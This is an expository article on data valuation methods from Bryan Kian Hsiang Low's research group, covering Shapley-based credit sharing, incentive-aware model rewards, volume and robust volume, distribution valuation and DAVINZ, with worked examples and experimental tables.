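# Bryan Kian Hsiang Low's research on data valuation in machine learning

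## What data valuation is and how the Shapley value shares credit

Data valuation is the branch of machine learning research that quantifies how much a dataset, or the party that supplied it, adds to what a model can learn. It has two main uses. Organizations that pool their data to train a joint model can use it to divide the payment. A single organization with one large dataset can use it to find the records worth keeping, since noisy and misleading records tend to get low values.

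Bryan Kian Hsiang Low is an associate professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and directs AI research at AI Singapore, according to his NUS staff page, *LOW Kian Hsiang*. His research group, GLOW.AI, has worked on data valuation since about 2020 and still listed it among its research themes in 2026.

Anyone running a data market has to decide how to divide the buyers' payments among the people who supply the data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, faced this problem while building a market with a large American hospital. In that market, patients submit parts of their medical records and analysts pay to train a model on them.

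### The ingredients of a value

In their 2022 survey, *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, Sim, Xu and Low build every valuation from three ingredients: the data, the learning algorithm and the utility. The data is divided into datasets that each belong to a data owner, a party that contributes one dataset to the joint model. The learning algorithm turns data into a model, and the same records may be worth a lot to one algorithm and little to another. The utility is a number that measures how good a pooled dataset is.

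The utility is usually the trained model's accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training to measure performance. A utility can also be computed directly from the data, without using a model. The survey lists ten principles for choosing a utility, and some of them favor different kinds of data. For example, one favors data that resembles everyone's pooled data, while another favors data that spreads widely over the possible inputs.

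Some notation makes the rest easier. A coalition is any subset of the data owners, whose datasets are pooled. Write $v(C)$ for the utility of coalition $C$, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ owners. The marginal contribution of owner $i$ to a coalition is the rise in utility when $i$'s data joins it:

$$v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$$

Any sensible value for $i$ should depend on these differences. But there are many coalitions, and an owner may be essential to one and unnecessary to another.

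### From leave-one-out to the Shapley value

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which values an owner's data by how much utility falls when that data is removed from the full pool, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. It measures the data's contribution to only one coalition, that of all the other owners.

In an example with three hospitals, A and B hold the same records, which are worth 6 whether one or both contribute. Hospital C holds different records, which add 4 to any coalition, so the full pool is worth 10. Removing either A or B changes nothing, because the other still supplies the same records. Removing C lowers the utility to 6. The leave-one-out values of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 4.

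Leave-one-out is plainly a bad way to pay people. Six of the ten units of utility are credited to nobody, although they would not exist if both A and B were missing, and A gets the same value as a hospital that submitted an empty file. Sim, Xu and Low point out that the problem extends beyond exact copies, which are the extreme case. Under many utilities, each extra dataset adds less as the pool grows, so with enough owners everyone's leave-one-out value drifts toward zero.

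The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, looks at every coalition instead. Imagine the owners joining one at a time in some order, with each credited for its marginal contribution on arrival. An owner's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i}) \right]$$

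Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the coalition of owners who arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$. The three hospitals can arrive in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and earns 6 each time. In the other three, B has already brought the records, so A earns nothing. A's average is 3, and so is B's. C earns 4 in every order. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to the full 10.

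C now outranks A because B joined, even though A's data alone is worth 6 and C's alone only 4. Without B, A would have a Shapley value of 6 and C would have 4. Sim, Xu and Low treat this dependence on other people's data as desirable, since a dataset that somebody else can replace is worth less to the pool. But it means A cannot know how much credit its records will get until it knows who else will contribute.

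The usual argument for the Shapley value is a theorem. As Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set it out, exactly one way of dividing the utility has all four of these properties:

- **Uselessness:** an owner whose data adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two owners who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value, as A and B do.
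- **Group rationality:** the values add up to the utility of the full pool. Leave-one-out fails here, unless someone rescales its values afterwards.
- **Additivity:** if the utility is the sum of two utilities, each owner's value is the sum of its values under the two. Two servers holding separate validation sets could then each compute their part alone.

The 2022 survey lists these four among nine properties one might want in a valuation, and the Shapley value does not have all nine.

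| Desired property | What it requires | Does the Shapley value have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low computational cost | Few utilities to compute, each of them cheap | Only by approximation |
| Dependence on other data | An owner's relative value responds to what others bring | Yes |
| Clone robustness | Joining twice under two names does not raise an owner's total | No |
| Uselessness | Data that never helps gets zero | Yes |
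| Symmetry | Equal contributions get equal values | Yes |
| Strict desirability | An owner who adds more to some coalition, and less to none, gets more | Yes |
| Group rationality | Values add up to the full utility | Yes |
| Additivity | Values under summed utilities add up | Yes |
| Stability under small changes | A slight change in the data or algorithm barely moves the values | No |

The theorem makes the Shapley value the only choice when an application needs all four properties, but Sim, Xu and Low doubt that every application does. Group rationality hardly matters if the owners will rescale the values to split a fixed sum, or if only the ranking counts. Additivity hardly matters if one central party does all the computing. If either property is not required, there are alternatives to the Shapley value, such as the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition equal weight in the average.

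### Paying owners in models

So far we have taken the utility as given. Low's group proposed one in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), along with an unusual way to reward data owners based on it. The scheme is meant for hospitals, farmers and property agencies that want better predictions more than money and may have no revenue to share. A trusted central party collects the data and gives each owner a model, and owners who contributed more get better models.

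The utility is information gain. A Bayesian model keeps a whole probability distribution over its parameters $\theta$ instead of one best setting, and the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain that distribution is. Information gain is the drop in entropy after the model has seen a coalition's data $D_C$:

$$v(C) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D_C)$$

The measure does not require a validation set, and it never decreases when data is added. If the datasets are independent given the parameters, a dataset adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

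This measure can miss errors in the data. For Bayesian linear regression, the formula becomes $\frac{1}{2}\log|I + \Sigma_0 X^\top X/\sigma^2|$, where $X$ holds the inputs, $\Sigma_0$ describes the uncertainty before training and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outputs. The formula doesn't include the outputs themselves, so at the same assumed noise level, a hospital that had recorded the wrong outcome for half its patients would score as well as one with the same inputs and correct outcomes. Sim, Zhang and colleagues assume that data owners don't commit fraud, but honest owners can still make careless errors in their records.

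The formula also treats a repeated record as a new measurement, so copying data raises the information gain. With a single input feature, $\Sigma_0$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, and inputs whose squares sum to 10, duplicating every record raises it from 1.20 to 1.52. The utilities in the hospital example, where B's copies add nothing to A's records, are therefore assumed values, not information gains.

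Models differ from money in that the central party can copy them for free. The rewards need not add up to $v(N)$, and in principle every owner could have the best model. Owner $i$ receives a model of value

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} \times v(N)$$

where $\phi^*$ is the largest Shapley value among the owners and the exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The top contributor always gets the full model. For everyone else, $\rho$ decides how much a lower Shapley value costs.

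For the hospitals, $\phi^*$ is C's Shapley value of 4, and $v(N)$ is 10. C gets a model worth 10 at every $\rho$, and lowering $\rho$ shrinks its lead by raising the rewards of A and B. At $\rho = 1$, rewards are proportional to Shapley values, so A and B each get a model worth $\frac{3}{4} \times 10 = 7.5$. At $\rho = 0.5$, their models are worth about 8.7. At $\rho = 0$, all three hospitals get 10, which maximizes the total benefit but abandons fairness, since a hospital with an empty file would also get 10.

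Even at $\rho = 1$, A and B receive models worth more than the 6 they could manage alone, but joining does not always leave an owner better off. Sim, Zhang and colleagues give the case of two owners whose data is worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. The Shapley values are 5 and 3, so at $\rho = 1$ the second owner receives a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it had alone, and has no reason to join. Lowering $\rho$ to about 0.92 raises its reward to 5. A similar calculation gives a $\rho$ low enough that no group of owners would all gain by leaving together. Among the hospitals, A would prefer to drop B and work with C alone, but C already has the best model on offer, and its reward would fall to 6.7 if the two worked alone at $\rho = 1$.

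To produce a model of exactly the right quality, the central party adds random noise to the outputs in the other owners' data before training. It leaves the recipient's own data clean so that the recipient cannot improve the model by retraining on that data. The model is worth $v(N)$ with no noise and only as much as one the recipient could have built alone with unlimited noise. A root-finding routine finds the noise level in between that gives the right quality.

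Sim, Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on artificial data, records of 442 diabetes patients and California house prices, mostly with three owners. Better rewards usually meant better predictions on test data. But in the diabetes and housing experiments, about 15% of the models given as rewards predicted worse than the one the owner could have trained alone, despite their higher information gain. Whether an owner's predictions improved also depended heavily on the choice of model. On the diabetes data with $\rho = 0.5$, predictions improved in 631 of 750 results under a suitable model, but in only 388 under a poorly chosen one.

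The 2020 scheme's fairness conditions do not settle which formula to use, and Sim, Zhang and colleagues noted in a footnote that values other than Shapley's would also do. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) keeps the exponent but averages the percentage rise in utility instead of the absolute rise, counting zero for whoever arrives first. It proves that this version also meets the fairness conditions, two of them in slightly weaker form. In the hospital example, at $\rho = 1$, A's model would be worth 7.5 under the 2020 scheme but 5.6 under the ratio-based version, which is less than A has alone. Filter and colleagues compared the two versions only on seven artificial owners, so there is little evidence about which suits real collaborations.

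Even symmetry is questionable when owners join at different times. If A commits its records a year before B, A bears the risk that the project fails. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, a later paper from Low's group, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) require equal rewards for equal data only when owners join at the same time, and otherwise let the earlier owner receive more. They note that dividing Shapley values by waiting time does not work, because a latecomer can receive less than its data is worth alone.

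### Two practical obstacles

Sim, Zhang and colleagues say that validation accuracy would be the better utility if all owners could agree on a validation set, but they doubt that owners can. One hospital may care most about predictions for women and another about predictions for the young, so whoever picks the patients in the validation set also decides who is rewarded. The researchers divided 800 training records among owners in five ways and scored each division against ten validation sets of 200 records. The owners' shares varied widely between validation sets and were markedly lower for owners whose data looked least like the validation set. Information gain avoids disagreement over the validation set but requires the owners to agree on a Bayesian model. The group's later volume method scores the inputs without a model.

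The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require the utility of every coalition, and $n$ owners form $2^n - 1$ non-empty coalitions, which is 7 for three hospitals and more than a million for twenty. If each utility took an hour of training, computing them all for twenty hospitals would take about 120 years. Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the work but introduces some error, and Sim, Zhang and colleagues used 3,000 sampled orders even for ten owners. Jia and colleagues calculate that the number of utilities needed for sampling still grows slightly faster than the square of the number of contributors. With a deep neural network, computing each utility can mean training a model from scratch. DAVINZ, the group's 2022 method, avoids this training by scoring data with an untrained network.

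## Scoring data without a validation set: the volume method

Hospitals that cannot agree on a validation set can still score their data with a utility that depends only on the inputs they bring. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, proposed one from Low's group. Their premise is that a more diverse dataset is worth more, and they measure diversity by volume:

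$$\mathrm{Vol}(X) = \sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}$$

The matrix $X$ has one row per data point and one column per input feature. With two features and two points, volume is the area of the parallelogram whose sides are the arrows from the origin to each point. The points (1,0) and (0,1) have volume 1, while (1,0) and (2,0) have volume 0 because they lie on the same line through the origin.

Adding a point never lowers the volume. If an owner adds $m$ copies of a point $x$, the volume grows by the factor

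$$\sqrt{1 + m\,x(X^\top X)^{-1}x^\top}$$

which is large when $x$ lies far out in a direction that the existing data barely covers.

The volume is zero if a dataset has fewer points than features, or if one feature is an exact combination of others, such as an annual salary that is always twelve times the monthly salary. Xu and colleagues therefore remove redundant features first. They then use volume as the utility in the Shapley formula, in place of validation accuracy. The calculation uses no model and no labels (the outputs recorded for each input).

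### What the proofs cover

Why should spread-out inputs make for good predictions? With a single input feature, there is a neat answer. Squared volume is then just the sum of the squared inputs. Suppose owners A and B each fit a straight line through the origin by least squares, with slopes $w_A$ and $w_B$, and let $L$ be a line's squared error on their pooled data. Xu and colleagues prove that

$$L(w_A) - L(w_B) = (w_A - w_B)^2\,(V_B^2 - V_A^2)$$

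where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two volumes. The first factor is never negative, so the owner with the larger volume never has the larger error, whatever the labels are. This happens because the best line for the pool has a slope that averages $w_A$ and $w_B$, weighted by squared volume. The dataset with more volume pulls the pool's line toward its own.

But this means that the larger-volume dataset is evaluated partly against its own labels. Suppose the true output always equals the input. A has one record, with input 3 and a wrong output of 0, and B has one record, with input 1 and the correct output of 1. A's slope is 0 and B's is 1. On the pooled data, A's squared error is 1 and B's is 9, as the theorem requires, although B has the true line. The theorem concerns how well each line fits the pooled data, which is a good standard only if the pooled labels are good.

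With two or more features, even agreement with the pool is no longer certain. The determinant combines the spread in every direction into one number, which doesn't show which direction matters. For example, a dataset with the points (3,0) and (0,1) has volume 3, and one with (1,0) and (0,2) has volume 2. If the output depends only on the second feature, the dataset with less volume gives a better estimate of that dependence. Xu and colleagues construct their own counterexample with two datasets of three points each. When they change the labels but keep the inputs fixed, the dataset with more volume goes from predicting better to predicting worse.

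They also study a second measure, called bias. Least squares computes coefficients by multiplying the labels by a matrix called the pseudo-inverse, which depends only on the inputs. Bias is the distance between the pseudo-inverse of one owner's data and that of the pooled data. With one feature, more volume always means less bias, for any number of owners. With more features, the result needs extra conditions, such as one volume being far larger than the other.

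To see how often the relationships hold anyway, Xu and colleagues ran 500 trials in each of several settings, drawing two datasets of equal size from the same distribution each time. The dataset with more volume had the smaller bias in over 80% of trials. With one feature, the theorem guarantees that this dataset never has the larger prediction error. For up to 10 features, Xu and colleagues report only that it had the smaller error in more than half of the trials, where random guessing would be right in half. The test was hard because the two datasets differed only by chance, and data from real hospitals would differ more. Still, the result is weak evidence that volume predicts accuracy, which is what matters to a buyer.

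### Copying data, and the repair

A more obvious problem with volume is that an owner can raise it by copying data, a form of cheating called replication. The points (1,0) and (0,1) have a volume of 1. Adding three copies of the first point changes $X^\top X$ from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, which doubles the volume to 2. Adding ninety-nine copies instead would raise it to 10, and there is no upper limit.

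Xu and colleagues' repair, robust volume, first divides the input space into cubes of width $\omega$. It replaces all the points in each occupied cube with their mean, which gives a shorter matrix $\tilde{X}$. It then multiplies the volume of $\tilde{X}$ by a small bonus for the number of points in each cube:

$$\mathrm{RV}(X;\omega) = \mathrm{Vol}(\tilde{X}) \times \prod_i \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = 1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^{\phi_i}$$

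Here $\phi_i$ is the number of points in cube $i$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the buyer chooses. Each extra copy adds a higher power of $\alpha$, so for $\alpha$ below 1 the bonus cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and cubes small enough to separate the two original points, each cube starts with a bonus of 1.05, and the robust volume is $1.05^2 = 1.1025$. Adding three copies of the first point raises its cube's bonus to about 1.0526 and the robust volume to about 1.1053. This is an increase of 0.25%, compared with 100% for plain volume, and even a million copies would raise the robust volume hardly any further.

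In general, a dataset's robust volume before any copying is at least $(1-\alpha)^k$ times the most that copying could make it, where $k$ is the number of occupied cubes. In the example, this limits the gain from copying to about 11%, although copying both points indefinitely would add only 0.5%. A large dataset occupies many cubes, so it needs a smaller $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1/(10n)$, where $n$ is the number of points before copying, limits the gain to roughly 10%. The buyer cannot see $n$, so Xu and colleagues estimate it by the number of occupied cubes.

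The proof assumes that the cheat copies every point in a cube equally often. Copying only one point would also move the cube's mean toward it, but the mean would stay inside the cube.

The width $\omega$ is harder to choose because wide cubes catch copies that a cheat has disguised with a little noise, but also merge records that are really different. In the example, a cube wide enough to hold both original points would replace them with the single point (0.5, 0.5), and the volume would fall to zero. For standardized features, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Xu and colleagues use a width of 0.1 and find that owners' relative values change little for any width below 0.5.

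Xu and colleagues also tested copies disguised with random noise. With a width of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the robust volume almost constant. At 0.03, the copies inflated it, though less than they inflated plain volume, and the protection weakened as the noise grew. A cheat who knows the width can therefore gain more from noisy copies than from exact ones. They leave more sophisticated copying to future work.

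### The 2021 experiments

In one set of experiments, Xu and colleagues simulated eight data owners with records of credit card transactions or of Uber and Lyft rides, and predicted the transaction amount or the fare. They added or removed whole datasets in order of robust volume and averaged the results over 50 random trials. Adding a dataset with a high robust volume lowered the training error, and removing one raised it. Test errors followed the same pattern with more scatter. Experiments on used-car prices and hotel ratings gave similar results, so a buyer with a small budget has some reason to start with the datasets that have the highest robust volume.

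In the copying experiments, one of three data owners copied its data up to 100 times. The experiments used data on California and Kings County house prices, US census incomes and the ages of people in photographs. Shapley values based on validation error were the reference because they had been robust to copying in an earlier test. Shapley values based on plain volume or information gain rose quickly over the first 20 copies, while those based on robust volume stayed flat.

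The table compares each method's values with the reference on the California data, averaged over different amounts of copying. Each cell gives the cosine similarity followed by the Pearson correlation, and a perfect score on both is 1. All the methods except leave-one-out compute Shapley values.

| The three owners' data | Leave-one-out | Information gain | Volume | Robust volume, ω = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
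| Random samples, owners 1 and 2 identical | 0.73, −0.99 | 0.64, −0.90 | 0.79, −0.89 | 0.96, 0.77 |
| Separate input ranges | 0.82, −0.46 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.70 |
| Fully overlapping input ranges | 0.41, −0.49 | 0.64, −0.76 | 0.78, −0.78 | 1.00, −0.78 |
| Owner 3 has 10% of owner 1's data | 0.80, −0.34 | 0.64, −0.89 | 0.78, −0.89 | 0.98, 0.81 |
| Owner 3 has all of owner 1's data | 0.77, −0.59 | 0.65, −0.72 | 0.81, −0.66 | 0.95, 0.92 |

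Robust volume has the highest cosine similarity in every row. The third row looks odd, though, because its cosine similarity is near-perfect but its correlation is −0.78. The supplement says the comparison is of "relative valuations", which presumably means the three owners' shares of the total. Each correlation would then be calculated from three pairs of numbers.

Suppose one method gives shares of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the other gives 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. The cosine similarity is 0.999 because both are close to an equal split. The Pearson correlation is −1 because it subtracts each method's average first, so it depends only on the small differences from that average. When the owners' data overlap fully, their shares should be nearly equal, so a negative correlation is weak evidence that the methods disagree.

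That is not a reason to dismiss every negative correlation. Across the four sources of data, robust volume with a width of 0.05 correlates negatively with the reference in 8 of 20 settings. In one of these, the Kings County data when the third owner has all of the first owner's records, the correlation is −0.98 and the cosine similarity is only 0.94, so the two methods differ noticeably on who deserves more.

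The validation-based values used as a reference are imperfect too, because they depend on what error the researchers assign to having no data at all. In a test with three equally good artificial datasets, the first owner's value was 0.346, 0.183 or 0.330, depending on this choice. The experiments give good evidence that robust volume resists plain copying, but weaker evidence that it ranks owners as a validation set would.

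### Labels and outliers

The most common objection to volume is that it ignores labels. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LAVA* that it therefore cannot detect labeling errors. (They describe volume as using the trace of $X^\top X$ when it uses the determinant, but this doesn't affect the objection.) They add that computing Shapley values on top of volume would still take a lot of computation when valuing individual points in a large dataset. Their own method measures the distance between the training data, including its labels, and a validation set, so it doesn't help data owners who cannot agree on one.

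Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that volume ignores labels when the labels are noisy, or when the validation set differs from the data the model will be used on. That is reasonable if everyone's labels are about equally bad, but if most of the errors come from one hospital, its mislabeled data still scores as high as it would with correct labels.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, tested volume-based Shapley alongside ten other valuation methods. The four tasks were finding wrong labels, finding noisy inputs, and predicting how accuracy changes as the most valuable points are removed from the training set or the least valuable ones are added. Volume-based Shapley was the only method that the summary table rates as similar to or worse than random scores on all four, though the text says that every method but one beat random on the removal task. Jiang and colleagues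 attribute the poor results to the method's not using labels. The failure on noisy inputs probably has another cause, since random noise tends to spread points out and so raise their volume.

The benchmark scores single points, whereas Xu and colleagues valued whole datasets, so it does not quite test what the 2021 paper proposed. In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) say that volume and other dataset-level measures do not extend naturally to individual points, and they leave volume out of their experiments. It is also unclear whether Jiang and colleagues ran plain or robust volume. Their paper gives the formula for plain volume, but the documentation for OpenDataVal's *RobustVolumeShapley* lists robust volume as the default.

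Outliers are a separate problem. Adding the point (10,0) to (1,0) and (0,1), without standardizing, raises the volume from 1 to about 10. The new point could be a rare and informative patient or a misplaced decimal. Robust volume does not prevent this, because an outlier is alone in its cube.

Xu and colleagues exclude outliers, which they say do not represent the true distribution, but they want rare points to be valued more highly. When they gave three owners the lower, middle and upper thirds of each input's range, every method they tried valued the middle owner's data least. Buyers have difficulty telling rare data from wrong data, and volume does not distinguish the two.

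*Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores* (2025) uses a related measure that values a point by how far it extends the set of directions a dataset covers. Once the data covers every direction, another point adds nothing. If a dataset already contained (1,0) and (0,1), the measure would not reward a copy of either point or the outlier (10,0), but it would not reward a useful new record either.

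Later work tends to treat volume as a separate way of valuing data rather than an approximation of accuracy-based values. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) lists robust volume among methods that reduce the practical limitations of Shapley values but generally "define different valuation rules or proxies."

### Valuing the source behind a sample

Three of the volume paper's four authors later took a different approach in *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper considers a buyer who sees only a small preview from each data owner and must decide whose full dataset or data stream to buy. The buyer therefore needs to value the distribution that produced the preview.

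They assume that there is one ideal distribution $P^*$, which nobody knows, and that each owner's data mixes it with something else:

$$P_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)P^* + \varepsilon_i Q_i$$

Under the Huber model, a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of owner $i$'s data comes from an outlier distribution $Q_i$, which can be anything, and the rest comes from $P^*$. The value of the owner's distribution $P_i$ is minus its distance from $P^*$, so the best possible value is zero. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many smooth functions under the two distributions and takes the largest gap. The value then equals $-\varepsilon_i$ times the distance between $Q_i$ and $P^*$.

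A validation set would normally stand in for the ideal distribution $P^*$. Xu, Wang and colleagues instead use an equal mixture of all the owners' data. They argue that equal weights are the safest choice in the worst case for someone who knows nothing about the owners. They also prove that the resulting error is at most the fraction of outliers in the mixture times the distance between those outliers and $P^*$. The method therefore needs pooled data that is close to $P^*$ instead of a validation set.

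The method can fail if several owners share the same fault. Suppose one hospital's data is perfect, and in each of two others 40% of the data comes from the same faulty scanner. An equal mixture of the three hospitals' data is then about 27% faulty. The perfect hospital's data is 27 percentage points away from that mixture and the other two hospitals' data only 13, so the method ranks the perfect hospital last.

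Xu, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's values correlated with the test performance of models trained on the owners' data. On a mix of two house-price datasets, MMD's correlation was 0.90 with a validation set and 0.77 with the equal mixture. On two image datasets, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.56. A squared version of MMD did about as well, and did better on census incomes.

Information gain and volume performed poorly in the tests on house prices and census incomes. Xu, Wang and colleagues argue that a method with no reference cannot account for differences between the owners' distributions. They also built a version of their own method that explicitly uses labels. It reached 0.99 on the images with a validation set, but they could not apply it without one.

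## Scoring data without training a network: DAVINZ

Even when data owners agree on a validation set, using it to value their data can be too slow, because every coalition needs its own trained model. *DAVINZ* (Wu, Shu and Low, 2022) reports timings for ten data owners, each with at least 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Leave-one-out values require 11 networks, one trained on all the data and one trained without each owner's data, and training them took 89 minutes on a single graphics processor. Exact Shapley values require 1,023 networks. At the same rate of about eight minutes per network, training them would take more than five days, although small coalitions would train faster.

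DAVINZ ("data valuation at initialization") skips the training. It uses a network's random starting weights to estimate how well the network would perform after training. This estimate is the utility in the usual Shapley or leave-one-out formula.

### The neural tangent kernel

An untrained network's predictions are useless, but its gradients are not. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much a small change in each weight would move the network's output $f$ on input $x$. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares the gradients of two inputs by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

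$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

When this number is large and positive, a training step that raises the output on $x$ also raises it on $x'$. When it is zero, training on one input does not immediately change the output on the other.

The kernel generally changes during training because the weights do. But Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that as a network's layers get wider, its starting kernel approaches a fixed matrix that describes how the network learns. The starting kernel of a very wide network therefore indicates which datasets will be easy to learn. Real networks have limited width, so this holds only approximately.

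### Turning an error bound into a score

Suppose a network trains on a dataset $S$ of $m$ points, and $T$ is the validation set. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network's error on new data like $T$ is at most

$$L_S + 2\rho\sqrt{\frac{\hat{y}^\top \Theta_0^{-1}\hat{y}}{m}} + d(T,S) + \varepsilon$$

Here $L_S$ is the error on the training data, $\rho$ is a cap on the size of the gradients, and $\Theta_0$ is the $m \times m$ matrix of kernel values at the starting weights. The vector $\hat{y}$ contains the difference between each label and the untrained network's output. The square-root term measures how hard the dataset is to fit. The distance $d(T,S)$ measures how much the dataset's inputs differ from the validation inputs, using a version of the maximum mean discrepancy.

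A children's hospital might contribute records that a model meant for patients of all ages could easily fit, but the distance term would still lower their score.

DAVINZ keeps the two middle terms and reverses their sign, so that a higher score is better and the best possible score is zero:

$$\nu(S) = -\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\hat{y}^\top \Theta_0^{-1}\hat{y}}{m}} - d(T,S)$$

A dataset of two points shows how the difficulty term works. Let

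$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal 1 means raising the output on one point also raises it on the other. If both outputs need to rise by 1, the gaps are (1,1) and the square root is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. If one needs to rise by 1 and the other to fall by 1, the gaps are (1,−1) and the square root is 1. The second dataset is harder because similar inputs have conflicting labels, as often happens when a label is wrong. Volume ignores labels, so it would be the same for both datasets.

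The score can still miss consistent errors. Gaps of (−1,−1) also give 0.58, because reversing every sign leaves the term unchanged. If a hospital codes "sick" as 1 and "healthy" as −1 but swaps the two in all its records, its score barely changes when the untrained outputs are near zero. The distance term doesn't detect the swap either, because it compares only inputs and doesn't use the validation labels.

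The full bound covers this case through its last term, $\varepsilon$, which includes the errors that the best single network would make on the two kinds of data. These errors would be large for the hospital with swapped labels. Wu and colleagues drop $\varepsilon$, treating it as a constant that does not affect comparisons between datasets. They also drop $L_S$ because fully trained networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly.

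But $\varepsilon$ changes with the number of data points $m$, because it also contains the sampling term $4\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $\delta$ controls how often the bound may fail. At $\delta = 0.05$, this term falls from 0.59 for 100 points to 0.06 for 10,000. By treating $\varepsilon$ as constant, the score leaves out part of the benefit of having more data.

In the theorem, the weight $\kappa$ equals $2\rho$. In practice, Wu and colleagues choose it so that the two terms have the same average size across the owners' datasets. If two owners have difficulty terms of 0.58 and 1, and distances of 0.2 and 0.4, then $\kappa$ is 0.6/1.58, or 0.38, and the scores are −0.42 and −0.78. Adding a third owner would change $\kappa$ and therefore both scores. Wu and colleagues also suggest that buyers could set $\kappa$ themselves, choosing a large value when they trust the owners to supply relevant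 data and a small one when they don't.

### Shortcuts in computing the kernel

For large networks, the kernel itself has to be approximated. ResNet18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights, and its gradients for the 10,750 pooled images do not fit in a graphics processor's memory. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the images into 100 blocks and set the kernel to zero between images in different blocks. In a test on physics data, using 50 blocks gave a correlation of 0.994 with the reference values, compared with 0.996 for the exact kernel.

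The shortcut leaves out any conflict between points in different blocks. If the two points in the example were in separate blocks, the off-diagonal entries would be zero, and both pairs of labels would give 0.71. If the pooled images stay in owner order, few blocks contain data from two owners, so the difficulty term barely reflects whether one owner's labels contradict another's. Shuffling the images would help, but Wu and colleagues tried this only on the physics data, where it made little difference.

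Another weakness is that copying data can raise the score. With the exact kernel, duplicating both points in the agreeing example doubles $m$ without making the data harder to fit, so the difficulty term falls from 0.58 to 0.41. The distance term stays the same, so the score rises. With blocks, the gain depends on whether the copies share a block with the originals. Wu and colleagues do not test copying, although the group presented resistance to it as a main advantage of its volume method.

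### How well the scores match trained networks

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues drew 200 datasets of up to 10,000 MNIST images and trained a small network on each. The DAVINZ scores had a correlation of 0.954 with the networks' validation accuracy.

Dataset size alone could explain much of this. All 200 datasets were random draws from the same images, so they differed mainly in size, and both accuracy and the score tend to rise with size. A formula using only the number of images $m$, such as $-1/\sqrt{m}$, might have done about as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

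Another experiment used ten datasets of 10,000 images each, which mixed ordinary MNIST digits with MNIST-M, a version with random backgrounds. The share of MNIST-M rose in steps from 10% to 100%, and the validation set contained only MNIST-M. DAVINZ's correlation with true accuracy was 0.960, while the difficulty term alone did not follow the trend. The distance term is therefore useful when datasets differ in relevance, though a steady change in the mixture is an easy pattern to detect.

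In the main comparison, which is harder, each of ten owners held 1,000 to 1,250 images of a single class, such as zeros from MNIST or airplanes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. A third task was to predict the energy of a grid of atomic spins (the Ising model), with owners holding between 12 and 6,400 examples. The reference was the leave-one-out value from fully trained networks.

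The methods compared with DAVINZ included robust volume and influence functions. Influence functions use a network trained once on the full pool to estimate how removing data would change the network's validation loss. Each cell of the table gives the Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation (which compares only rankings), and the running time in minutes, in that order.

| Data and network | Training for 300 epochs | Influence functions | Robust volume | DAVINZ |
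|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG13 | 1.00, 0.98 (88.6) | 0.17, 0.30 (11.0) | −0.01, −0.14 (9.7) | 0.84, 0.52 (2.5) |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.99, 0.97 (185.9) | 0.42, 0.55 (22.6) | −0.36, −0.30 (18.8) | 0.85, 0.62 (3.3) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.53, 0.77 (88.4) | 0.55, 0.57 (11.0) | 0.17, 0.32 (9.6) | 0.46, 0.44 (2.0) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.63, 0.70 (211.8) | 0.08, 0.07 (26.3) | 0.18, 0.22 (21.6) | 0.55, 0.67 (3.2) |
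| Ising, MLP10 | 1.00, 0.98 (17.1) | 0.10, −0.01 (1.9) | 0.73, 0.70 (2.0) | 0.99, 0.91 (1.7) |
| Ising, CNN8 | 0.32, 0.27 (34.4) | 0.19, 0.00 (4.1) | 0.81, 0.82 (4.1) | 0.82, 0.70 (2.0) |

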